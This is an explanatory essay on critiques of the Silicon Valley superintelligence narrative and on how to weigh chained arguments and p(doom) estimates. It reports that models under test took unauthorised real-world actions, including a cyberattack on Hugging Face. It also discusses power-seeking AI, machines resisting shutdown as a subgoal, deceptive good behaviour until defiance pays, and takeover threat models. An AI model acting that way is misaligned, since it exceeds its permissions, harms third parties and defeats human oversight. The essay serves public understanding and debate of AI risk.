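# Critiques of Silicon Valley's superintelligence narrative, and why it persuades technically trained readers

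## What the superintelligence narrative claims and who disputes it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. No machine yet meets this definition. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a less demanding standard, met by AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Many people in the technology industry expect both within a few years. They think superintelligence will quickly follow AGI because of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. If the loop speeds up until AI is far beyond human ability, the result is called an intelligence explosion.

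According to the superintelligence narrative, AI will soon automate its own improvement, quickly surpass humans, and transform or end the human world. Critics call this a long chain of speculation rooted in science fiction, and some add that its form especially appeals to engineers and scientists. The dispute mixes up three questions: whether superintelligence is near, whether it is dangerous, and why people believe in it. Answering one does not settle the others. Even a perfect explanation of why programmers fear a machine takeover would not show whether one is coming. Rejecting the claim because of that explanation alone would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief's truth by its origin.

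### Three claims

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives the narrative its clearest short statement. He finds it among many people who work on AI and AI safety, in the rationalist community (the network around the blogs LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, where much of the case for AI risk took shape), and among effective altruists, who try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good. They hold that:

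1. Within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and the feedback will dramatically speed up progress.
2. This process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task.
3. Superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, where electricity and the internet took decades. A century of technological progress might fit into ten years.

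Williams points out that each claim predicts a direction, a speed and a scale. A critic can therefore accept that AI will help to build AI and still reject the timetable. The claims also depend on one another. If the feedback described in the first turns out to be weak, that removes the main reason to accept the "quickly" in the second.

None of Williams's three claims is about danger, so two people can accept all three and still disagree completely about whether humanity would survive superintelligence. The fear of extinction depends on a further argument about what a superintelligent machine would aim at and whether anyone could control it. That argument usually starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

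### From Good to "AI 2027"

The mechanism in the first claim dates from 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, who had been a wartime codebreaker with Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines than people can, and each new machine could design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. No one did. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. His prediction is harder to judge because he also said he would be surprised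 if the event came after 2030.

Bostrom developed these sketches into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which won over readers well outside philosophy. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski answered it on 29 October 2016 in a talk to web developers in Zagreb, subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Both men were then arguing about a hypothetical machine. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport says he thinks the release of ChatGPT led rationalists who had long asked what would happen if superintelligence arrived to ask what would happen when it did. Newport regards this shift as a leap of faith, though a believer would call it a response to new evidence.

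In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. The same year Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published a book whose title is its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument had many readers by then, but it became front-page news only in September 2026.

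### The quarrel of autumn 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude (Welch, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'*). He had worked for three years on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them but raced anyway because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. He insisted that the people who build AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and he denied that this was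 a marketing stunt.

Researchers had given such warnings when leaving AI companies before, but this time current employees publicly agreed. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come in the next few years, and that more senior employees were more concerned.

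People in the field call a number like Hubinger's a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. His was roughly in line with older ones. Nolan notes that in a 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

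In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that the resignation drew more attention than earlier warnings because people had become more receptive by September. Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. Some of the publicity was also planned. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal*, and Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027", the same day. Lambert sees this as opportunism rather than conspiracy, since nobody involved knew how far the posts would spread.

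These claims reached Washington. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's view that there was now a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown and warned that swarms of rogue agents might take control of the internet in as little as six months. Reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* brought his statement to the general public.

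The posts are good evidence about what people inside the companies believe, but much weaker evidence about what AI will do. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and veteran critic of the industry, makes roughly the same distinction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He defends Coxon against attempts to smear him and accepts that he can testify to the thinking at both companies, but thinks Coxon is simply wrong about extinction by 2030. The most common charge against the companies is that talk of doom inflates their valuations and invites regulation that would favour them. VandeHei and Allen report that charge but doubt it, because dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly frightened in private conversations over several months. They also concede that nobody outside the companies can check warnings this vague.

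The sharpest exchange that followed was between two writers outside the companies, Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and offered written arguments instead. He thought the dangers of AI were real but that "doomerism" might make matters worse. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, calling Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonourable. Pinker published a second essay on 23 November, one day after Williams tried to mark out a middle position.

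### Judging the argument and judging the people who make it

Lambert grants that many of the people who build AI foresaw its progress better than he did, but he also describes a "religious energy" inside the companies that he thinks distorts their sense of what comes next. Cegłowski built his 2016 talk around the same kind of doubt about how much outsiders should defer to the builders.

Cegłowski's *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his website Idle Words, begins by laying out Bostrom's argument as six premises, in terms a believer could accept. He illustrates the conclusion with a robot built to tell jokes, which improves itself over a weekend until the human species dies laughing. He admits that this is a caricature and says he wants to vaccinate his listeners against the idea. He then makes eleven short arguments against it, starting with the vagueness of the word "intelligence".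 After that, he turns to the effects of sincerely believing in superintelligence, which he says include grandiosity, a religious way of thinking and a taste for power.

He explains the change of target with a story in which people in robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener who takes the inside view judges the claim by the arguments for it, asking how the visitors know and why the UFO would come here. The visitors might answer every question and convince the listener. A listener who takes the outside view judges the claim by how similar claims, or similar groups of believers, have fared. The visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and everything the listener knows about such groups suggests a cult. On this view, the listener's failure to find a flaw in the arguments is information about the listener and only weak evidence about UFOs.

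Cegłowski took part of this argument from Scott Alexander. As a young man, Alexander read several crank histories, found each one convincing, and noticed that they contradicted one another. He concluded that he should not trust his own sense of being convinced. Engineers rarely learn that lesson at work, where an argument with no visible error is normally a reason to go ahead.

The outside view has a weakness, though, because its conclusion depends mostly on which comparison is chosen. Cegłowski chooses a UFO cult, but he opens his talk with a different comparison. In 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere. A stranger judging by appearances would have found that worry just as outlandish. The physicists calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear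 reactions were fairly well understood. Nobody has laws like that for machine intelligence, and their absence counts as much against confident reassurance as against confident predictions of doom.

The outside view can take in more than how believers look and behave. Williams applies it to the claim itself, arguing that readers should start with a strong presumption against the narrative because it predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and events on that scale almost never happen. He also applies it to track records, and thinks the believers have forecast AI's abilities better than many of their critics. Both uses help a reader judge whether the narrative is true, whereas Cegłowski's complaint about what the belief does to people mostly doesn't, because an idea can make its holders insufferable and still be correct.

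### What the critics deny

The critics hold different positions, and some would reject one another's arguments as firmly as they reject Bostrom's. It helps to sort them by what they deny.

Newport denies that superintelligence is possible soon. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written the day after Coxon's posts, he says that nobody knows how to build such a machine or even whether one is possible. He does not think that enlarging language models, the systems behind chatbots, will be enough, and he regards the claim that the models will work out the rest for themselves as a way of avoiding the technical question. In his earlier essay, he imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus, while the audience would first want to know why anyone expects there to be one.

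A reader who works on the safety of superintelligence, and who shares Newport's low opinion of language models, replied underneath that essay. The reader argued that a talk about fences would be sensible if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning the animal, and the supposed sceptics among them thought it would take fifteen years instead of five. The reply is a good one, because language models are only one route to superintelligence, and researchers who lose faith in them will look for another. Newport had also relied on the weakness of the coding models of the time, which he said struggled to get past simple demonstrations. That evidence is now out of date. Lambert, who doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion, now describes models as superhuman at pursuing goals in mathematics and software engineering. Newport's claim that important ideas are still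 missing does not depend on the coding models being weak.

Pinker disputes the idea that superintelligence would be dangerous by default. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) separates AI safety, which he supports, from AI doom. A few days later, Shermer (2026) interviewed him in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* about whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power, what "superintelligence" means, and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction and called Amodei deluded.

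The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the narrative is wrong about the speed of change. He and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions take time to adopt inventions. Williams is close to this view, which he calls responsible scepticism. He means doubt that acknowledges how fast AI is improving, and he doesn't apply the label to anyone who confidently predicts that current methods will soon stop producing progress. He also concedes that believers may well be right about where AI is heading, and that no argument he knows of rules out their timetable.

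James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present a godlike machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow rich. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, so that journalists treat its employees as the natural authorities on what their products will do. Cegłowski illustrated this worry with physicists so absorbed in whether they might ignite the atmosphere that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons. These criticisms concern power and attention,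 so they could all be true whether superintelligence is two years away or two hundred, but they don't show that any forecast of it is wrong.

### Who defends it

The defenders also differ, mainly in how certain they are. Bostrom defined superintelligence and made the most systematic case that it is dangerous, focusing on what could go wrong and how to prepare. Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI are close to certain that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they want governments to stop the work. Their certainty makes MIRI the critics' favourite target. They are also far more pessimistic than Hubinger, whose estimate of "greater than 10%" still treats survival as the more likely outcome.

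Alexander, the narrative's best-known popular advocate, co-wrote "AI 2027". Kokotajlo, who once worked at OpenAI, leads the AI Futures Project. His group added dates to the narrative, which makes it easier to refute than Bostrom's book. The narrative also has supporters who were not influenced by the rationalist blogs. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Ball recounts that the day after Coxon's posts, a BBC interviewer asked Hinton about Hubinger's figure, and Hinton called it "not unreasonable".

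## A chain of modest premises and very large stakes

Before Cegłowski could attack Bostrom's argument he had to state it. His version, in the text of the talk on Idle Words, has six premises:

1. Thinking minds exist, because people have them.
2. The brain is an ordinary arrangement of matter, though a very complicated one, so people who knew enough could reproduce its workings in electronics.
3. Many kinds of mind are possible, and no physical law stops intelligence at the human level.
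4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An electronic mind would work at the speed of electronics, in microseconds where people need hours.
6. Whatever else such a mind wanted, it would want to improve itself.

Anyone who accepts all six premises seems bound to accept Good's intelligence explosion as well. The explosion would run at electronic speed until it reached some natural limit, which may lie far above human intelligence.

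### Why the steps are easy to grant

Few technical readers will object to the early premises. The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the second because he thinks something extra happens in the brain at the quantum level, and a religious reader may hold that a mind needs a soul, but most engineers believe neither. Cegłowski supports the third premise with a comparison to speed. Before the industrial age, people who saw a cheetah might have thought that nothing could move faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could only produce one indirectly, through humans who built it. Engineers may likewise be able to build minds that evolution could never reach.

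This form suits people who work with proofs or code. If every line of a proof follows from earlier lines, the thousandth is as certain as the first. Programmers similarly build large systems from small parts that each work. Readers with this training look for the faulty line, and if they can't find one, they feel obliged to accept the result, however odd it is. The mathematician Timothy Gowers knew this about himself, and admits in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he put off reading about the subject partly because a convincing case would have brought moral duties he preferred to avoid. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian.

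Unlike the steps of a proof, claims about the world each carry some doubt, and the doubts accumulate. The first four premises on Cegłowski's list concern what is possible. The last two predict how a machine that nobody has built would behave, but they appear in the same format and tone, and the reader has just agreed to four near-truisms. The six premises include no date, so a person could accept them all and expect superintelligence in the year 2300. They also don't mention danger, which Cegłowski introduces after the list with the idea that an AI's values would be hostile by default, just as a plant on an alien planet would probably be poisonous by default.

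His story about a joke-telling robot illustrates the whole argument. A team rebuilds the robot every day, and its taste eventually becomes good enough that the designers take its advice about its own redesign. Left alone over a weekend, it improves the part of itself that is good at improving things and becomes so funny that its jokes kill people. When the survivors beg it to stop, it explains in a witty message that it doesn't mind whether people live or die and only wants to be funny. The message kills them, and the robot then builds spaceships to find other species to amuse.

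The story contains every part of Bostrom's case, including the harmless goal, the handover from human designers and the machine's indifference to its victims. It works as a vaccine because listeners follow a familiar sequence of steps to an ending they cannot believe, and they may be warier when they meet the sequence again. But it doesn't show which step is wrong. A believer can answer that the ending is silly only because jokes don't kill people, and Bostrom never supposed that they do.

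Matthew Graves, who answered the talk point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, thought the summary was good but corrected its last premise. Bostrom holds that self-improvement, where it is feasible, is a useful subgoal for many different goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself. Staying switched on is another such subgoal, since a machine will usually achieve more of its goals if it keeps running. A single brilliant but unambitious mind would refute the universal claim but not Bostrom's. The correction also makes the chain looser, because the machines that companies actually build may not have goals of that kind, and self-improvement may not be feasible.

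### How much being convinced is worth

Cegłowski wants his listeners to stop treating a lost argument as a reason to convert. He does not expect them to out-argue the believers, whom he calls "freakishly smart". He borrows Scott Alexander's idea of epistemic learned helplessness, a policy of refusing to be moved by arguments in a field where people know they can't tell good ones from bad. Alexander first published the essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, in 2013 and later reposted it on his old blog, Slate Star Codex. It began with a friend's complaint that most people lack the skill of believing arguments, meaning that they won't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea.

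His reason rests on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For the experience of hearing a convincing argument, the rule is:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of a case this convincing if the claim is true ÷ chance of a case this convincing if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a strange theory a 1 in 100 chance of being true before hearing the case for it. If false theories in that field attract equally convincing advocates, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the reader should stay at 1 in 100 even if they can't rebut the case. If a case this good is ten times as likely for a true theory as for a false one, the reader should move to about 9 in 100. Alexander thought the fraction was close to 1 for him in ancient history, where he had found one crank after another convincing, so he deferred to the professors.

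He suspected that engineers seldom learn this caution. He recalled a study that found terrorists to be disproportionately well-off and college-educated, many of them engineers, and suggested that a sufficiently clever engineer has "never been burned by arguments above his skill level". Such a person hears a good case for something dreadful and acts on it. Doctors, by contrast, have seen so many exciting medical findings collapse that they ignore new ones until a long series of studies has confirmed them. This is a psychiatrist's conjecture, and he offered no data to show that engineers are more gullible in general. He also trusts his own reasoning in most fields, and he is glad that some people never learn to ignore arguments, because only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. His later work on "AI 2027" suggests that he trusts his reasoning about AI too.

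Graves accepts the same standard. He writes that a useful argument is more likely to work when its conclusion is true, and he uses this test to criticize Cegłowski's comparison with cults. An objection of the form "people who talk like this are usually wrong" works just as well against the rare ones who are right. If the agronomist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, listeners could have dismissed him because almost nobody in history had done so.

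The two men differ mainly over whether AI is a field in which bad arguments get caught. Cegłowski calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment, and he says that people who feel confident after a long chain of abstract reasoning should not be running a culture. Graves concedes that the difficulty of testing is "a huge problem", but answers that some subjects don't allow trial and error. He argues that a builder of sandcastles can test every idea, but a designer of aeroplanes who relies on test flights will kill pilots, and nobody can run a trial of human extinction. Cegłowski's complaint was stronger in 2016 than it is now. People could then only speculate about whether an AI system would take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided an example, although the last steps of the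 argument remain as hard to test as they were.

### Multiplying the doubts

Pinker made the same complaint in remarks that the economist Tyler Cowen posted on Marginal Revolution as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023). He wrote that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and then lay out "a chain of abstract reasoning", adding one dubious assumption after another. If six steps are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 70% a step, it is about 12%. A reader can therefore find every step "probably right" and still reach a conclusion that is probably wrong. People easily overlook this. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (Van Gelder, 2016) discusses the failure to multiply along a chain of independent events as a basic error of judgement. It is related to the conjunction fallacy, the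 mistake of rating a detailed story as more likely than a vague one.

The calculation weakens Cegłowski's six premises less than those round figures suggest, because some premises are much more likely than others. A reader who gives each of the first four a 99% probability loses only about 4 percentage points of confidence before reaching the fifth. Nearly all the doubt concerns the last two, which are predictions, and pointing out the chain's length adds nothing to an argument about them.

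Yudkowsky has a more general reply, based on what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on Arbital, a reference site he helped create, illustrates it with a forecast about Donald Trump. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2% or less. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied that his chance of passing the other two was 25%, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

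Yudkowsky finds three errors in sums of this kind. The first concerns conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. The correct rule for a chain is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

A forecaster estimating Trump's chances at stage five must assume that he has passed the first four, and if he has, he is probably a stronger candidate than anyone thought. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each stage. His overall chance at each stage, considered on its own, is then 50%, as Silver estimated. But his chance of passing all six is 8%, because a candidate who passes one stage is more likely to pass the next. Once he had passed four, his chance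 of passing the last two would be 68%.

The second error is to overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump won so many delegates before the party's convention that the last stage on Silver's list, a fight at the convention, never took place. The third is that people hesitate to give probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make the product as low as he likes by adding stages. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way.

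That goes too far, as one of his own targets explained. The blogger Jeff Kaufman had used stages to estimate the odds that a person frozen after death would one day be revived, and Yudkowsky had held this up as a ridiculous example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every figure conditional on the earlier ones. He also said he had no motive to reach a low estimate, since he would have paid for the freezing if the odds had come out higher. Businesses use the same method to predict how many customers will get through each step on the way to a sale, and it works much better for them than guessing the total. But Kaufman agreed that it is hard to imagine a surprising early step vividly enough to revise the estimates for later ones.

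Multiplying the probabilities is therefore correct when every step is necessary and each probability assumes that the earlier steps hold. Cegłowski's sixth premise, that AI would improve itself, may not be a necessary step, because self-improvement is only one of several routes to superintelligence. People could also keep improving AI themselves until it surpassed them. The premise mostly affects how fast superintelligence would arrive.

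The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He divides the case for danger into six premises of his own and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. He puts little weight on recursive self-improvement. In 2023 a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, estimated probabilities for the same premises. Carlsmith published their figures beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

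| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Versions that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting versions that do | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
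| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | about 5% | about 0.2% |

When the superforecasters estimated the final outcome directly, they gave 1%, five times the product of their own figures. Yudkowsky's theory predicts this gap, although some of it may come from multiplying the medians of a group, since the result need not match what any member believes. The method's main benefit is that it shows where people disagree, which nobody could learn by comparing 5% with 1%. In the table, the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including the difficulty of building safe systems, but far less worried about the last three: whether such systems would do damage on that scale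 at all, whether the damage would grow until humanity lost power, and whether that loss would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith did not find their reasons very persuasive, and he regards the sixth premise as largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI used a shorter version of the argument, with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and added that even this was probably too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's own figures for the three premises give about 5%, so anyone who calls the argument a chain still has to estimate how probable each premise is.

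Splitting a forecast into pieces can also make disaster look more likely than it is. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog worked through five stages and put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, which he called insanely high. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused him of the multiple-stage fallacy and showed that the same method can produce a high estimate. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a cautious forecaster puts the chance of survival at 99% for each year because that feels reasonable. The chance of doom within the century is then 63%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a related habit. An advocate lists many separate routes to catastrophe, each with a modest probability, and the total becomes large even if each probability is only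 slightly too high.

### Small probabilities and enormous numbers

A reader who arrives at a low probability may still feel that the matter is urgent because the stakes are so high. Expected value combines probability and stakes by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500 has an expected value of £5. Gowers repeats a calculation of this type on behalf of Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save an expected eight million lives or more, a thousandth of everyone alive.

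Bostrom also counts people who have not been born. In *Superintelligence* he estimates that if humanity's descendants spread through the universe and run minds on computers, there could be at least 10⁵⁸ human lives. Cegłowski quotes Bostrom's illustration that if the happiness in each life were one teardrop of joy, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for far longer than the universe has existed.

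Numbers of this size change how the calculation behaves. Imagine a programmer who could give her career to fighting malaria and be certain of saving 1,000 lives. Alternatively she could work on AI, with one chance in 10³⁰ of being the person who prevents extinction:

10⁵⁸ lives × 1/10³⁰ = 10²⁸ expected lives

The calculation favors AI. If she has overestimated her chances by a factor of a trillion, the answer falls to 10¹⁶ lives, which still favors AI. Nobody can tell one chance in 10³⁰ from one in 10⁴², so nothing she could ever learn about AI would change the result.

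Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky named it after Pascal's argument that even a slim chance of heaven justifies belief in God, and Bostrom wrote the best-known version. In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fortune. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minuscule chance of getting it has a higher expected value than the contents of the wallet. One common answer is that the probability we assign to a promise should fall at least as fast as the reward grows, which keeps the expected value small, but philosophers haven't agreed on a rule that does this without creating other problems. In his essay on learned helplessness, Alexander says he has never heard a coherent refutation of Pascal's mugging and has never met anyone who lives by its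 reasoning.

Cegłowski thinks people in his industry do live by this reasoning. He calls enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities "the hallmark of AI alarmism". He says that for anyone who accepts the calculation, AI research matters more than work on malaria, war, starving children or global warming, and it is not rational to work on anything else. He recognized the reasoning from communism, under which people had to go without basic comforts because the world needed fixing first. He thinks it is a heavy burden for a twenty-year-old developer.

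The calculation also flatters programmers, because it implies that the most important job in history is the one they are already good at. Cegłowski calls the result "comic-book ethics", in which a few lone heroes save the world with technology and clever thinking. He complains that the industry is full of rich men who think they are Batman, and that none of them wants to be Robin. This flattery helps explain why the belief appeals to programmers and gives them good reason to check their calculations twice, but it doesn't show that the calculations are wrong.

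Graves replied that he wanted many more researchers on the problem and did not care who got the credit. He added that, with luck, the work would feel like normal research in ten years. Nearly ten years later, he looks about half right. AI companies routinely employ alignment teams, but a mathematician can still make news by giving up his subject to work on the problem. Tsimerman doesn't see himself as a lone hero, though. According to Gowers, he readily admits that a treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more good than any mathematician, and he left partly because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

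A Pascal's mugging depends on a probability too small for anyone to check. The better answer to that charge is that defenders don't think the probabilities are tiny. Pinker cites Alexander's estimates of one in five and one in three for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. At one in five, the expected deaths among people now alive exceed 1.6 billion, which is serious even without counting lives in other galaxies.

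The answer works for the danger as a whole but less well for a choice of career, which depends on how much one more person would reduce the danger. Suppose that a thousand mathematicians together achieved Tsimerman's 0.1 points. Each would save an expected 8,000 lives, which would make the career well worth choosing, again without counting trillions of future people. But the 0.1 is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. If it were a million times smaller, each mathematician would save less than a hundredth of a life, and an ordinary doctor would do more good. Without the astronomical numbers, the conclusion depends on evidence again, and the dispute is about where the probabilities come from.

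### What could make a p(doom) mean something

Pinker calls Alexander's figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, singles out in a mock letter to both men. Five years earlier, Carlsmith had said nearly the same of himself. His central estimate, he writes in a footnote, moves between about 1% and 10% "depending on my mood", and low and high guesses for his premises give anything from 1% to 40%. By May 2022 his overall figure had risen from 5% to more than 10%. He also warns that he mostly discusses AI with friends and colleagues who are unusually worried about it, which probably affects his judgement in ways he can't easily correct.

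The engineer Jake Gold argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says "10%", most people take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton found Hubinger's figure reasonable but said in the same interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

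Carlsmith publishes numbers anyway because he thinks vague wording is worse. A phrase such as "significant risk" can mean 1% to one reader and 50% to another, and they may never find out that they disagree. His figures are degrees of belief, and they are harder to check than a weather forecaster's. When a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about three in ten of them. Extinction happens once or not at all, so a p(doom) can't be checked against repeated outcomes.

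In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored experts' predictions by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Hubinger's statement meets the first two conditions, since it concerns the death of all humans within a decade. But waiting won't help if he turns out to be right, because nobody will be left to score the forecast, and it won't help much if he is wrong. Someone who puts the risk at 10% expects humanity to survive the decade with 90% probability, and someone who puts it at 1% expects survival with 99% probability, so if everyone is still here in 2036, that will favour the second person by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

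Smaller disasters offer a better test of forecasters. Tetlock is now part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters predict losses from AI at several scales, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Events at the lower end may well happen, and would show whether the forecasters deserve any trust about the upper end. Harford reports that the forecasters currently put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The method assumes that small disasters come before large ones. But Carlsmith suggests that a system with long-term goals of its own might behave well for years, until open defiance was worth the risk. On that view, a decade without disasters would be weak evidence of safety, though critics can fairly object that this makes the fear hard to refute.

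An estimate is also somewhat more trustworthy if it stays about the same when the question is asked differently. If a forecaster says 1% when asked directly but gets 0.2% by multiplying the probabilities of the separate premises, at least one of the two figures is not yet a considered belief. It also helps if people say what would change their minds. Graves ended his reply to Cegłowski with five propositions and said that losing his belief in any of them would make him much more sympathetic to the critics. One was that an AI could become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. Another was that self-improvement could compound with doubling times closer to weeks than to years, which people can at least measure. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an organised attempt to find such propositions. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting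 methods, brought together eleven people who were sceptical of AI catastrophe and eleven who feared it, and had them spend eight weeks working out what they really disagreed about.

Some decisions need a more precise risk estimate than others. A government that would require stricter testing of AI models whether the risk was 1% or 10% doesn't need to narrow Carlsmith's range. Halting the technology altogether, as MIRI wants, would mean giving up far more, so a government considering that has good reason to care whether Carlsmith's 5% or Soares's 77% is closer to the truth.

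## Analogies about intelligence, power and motives

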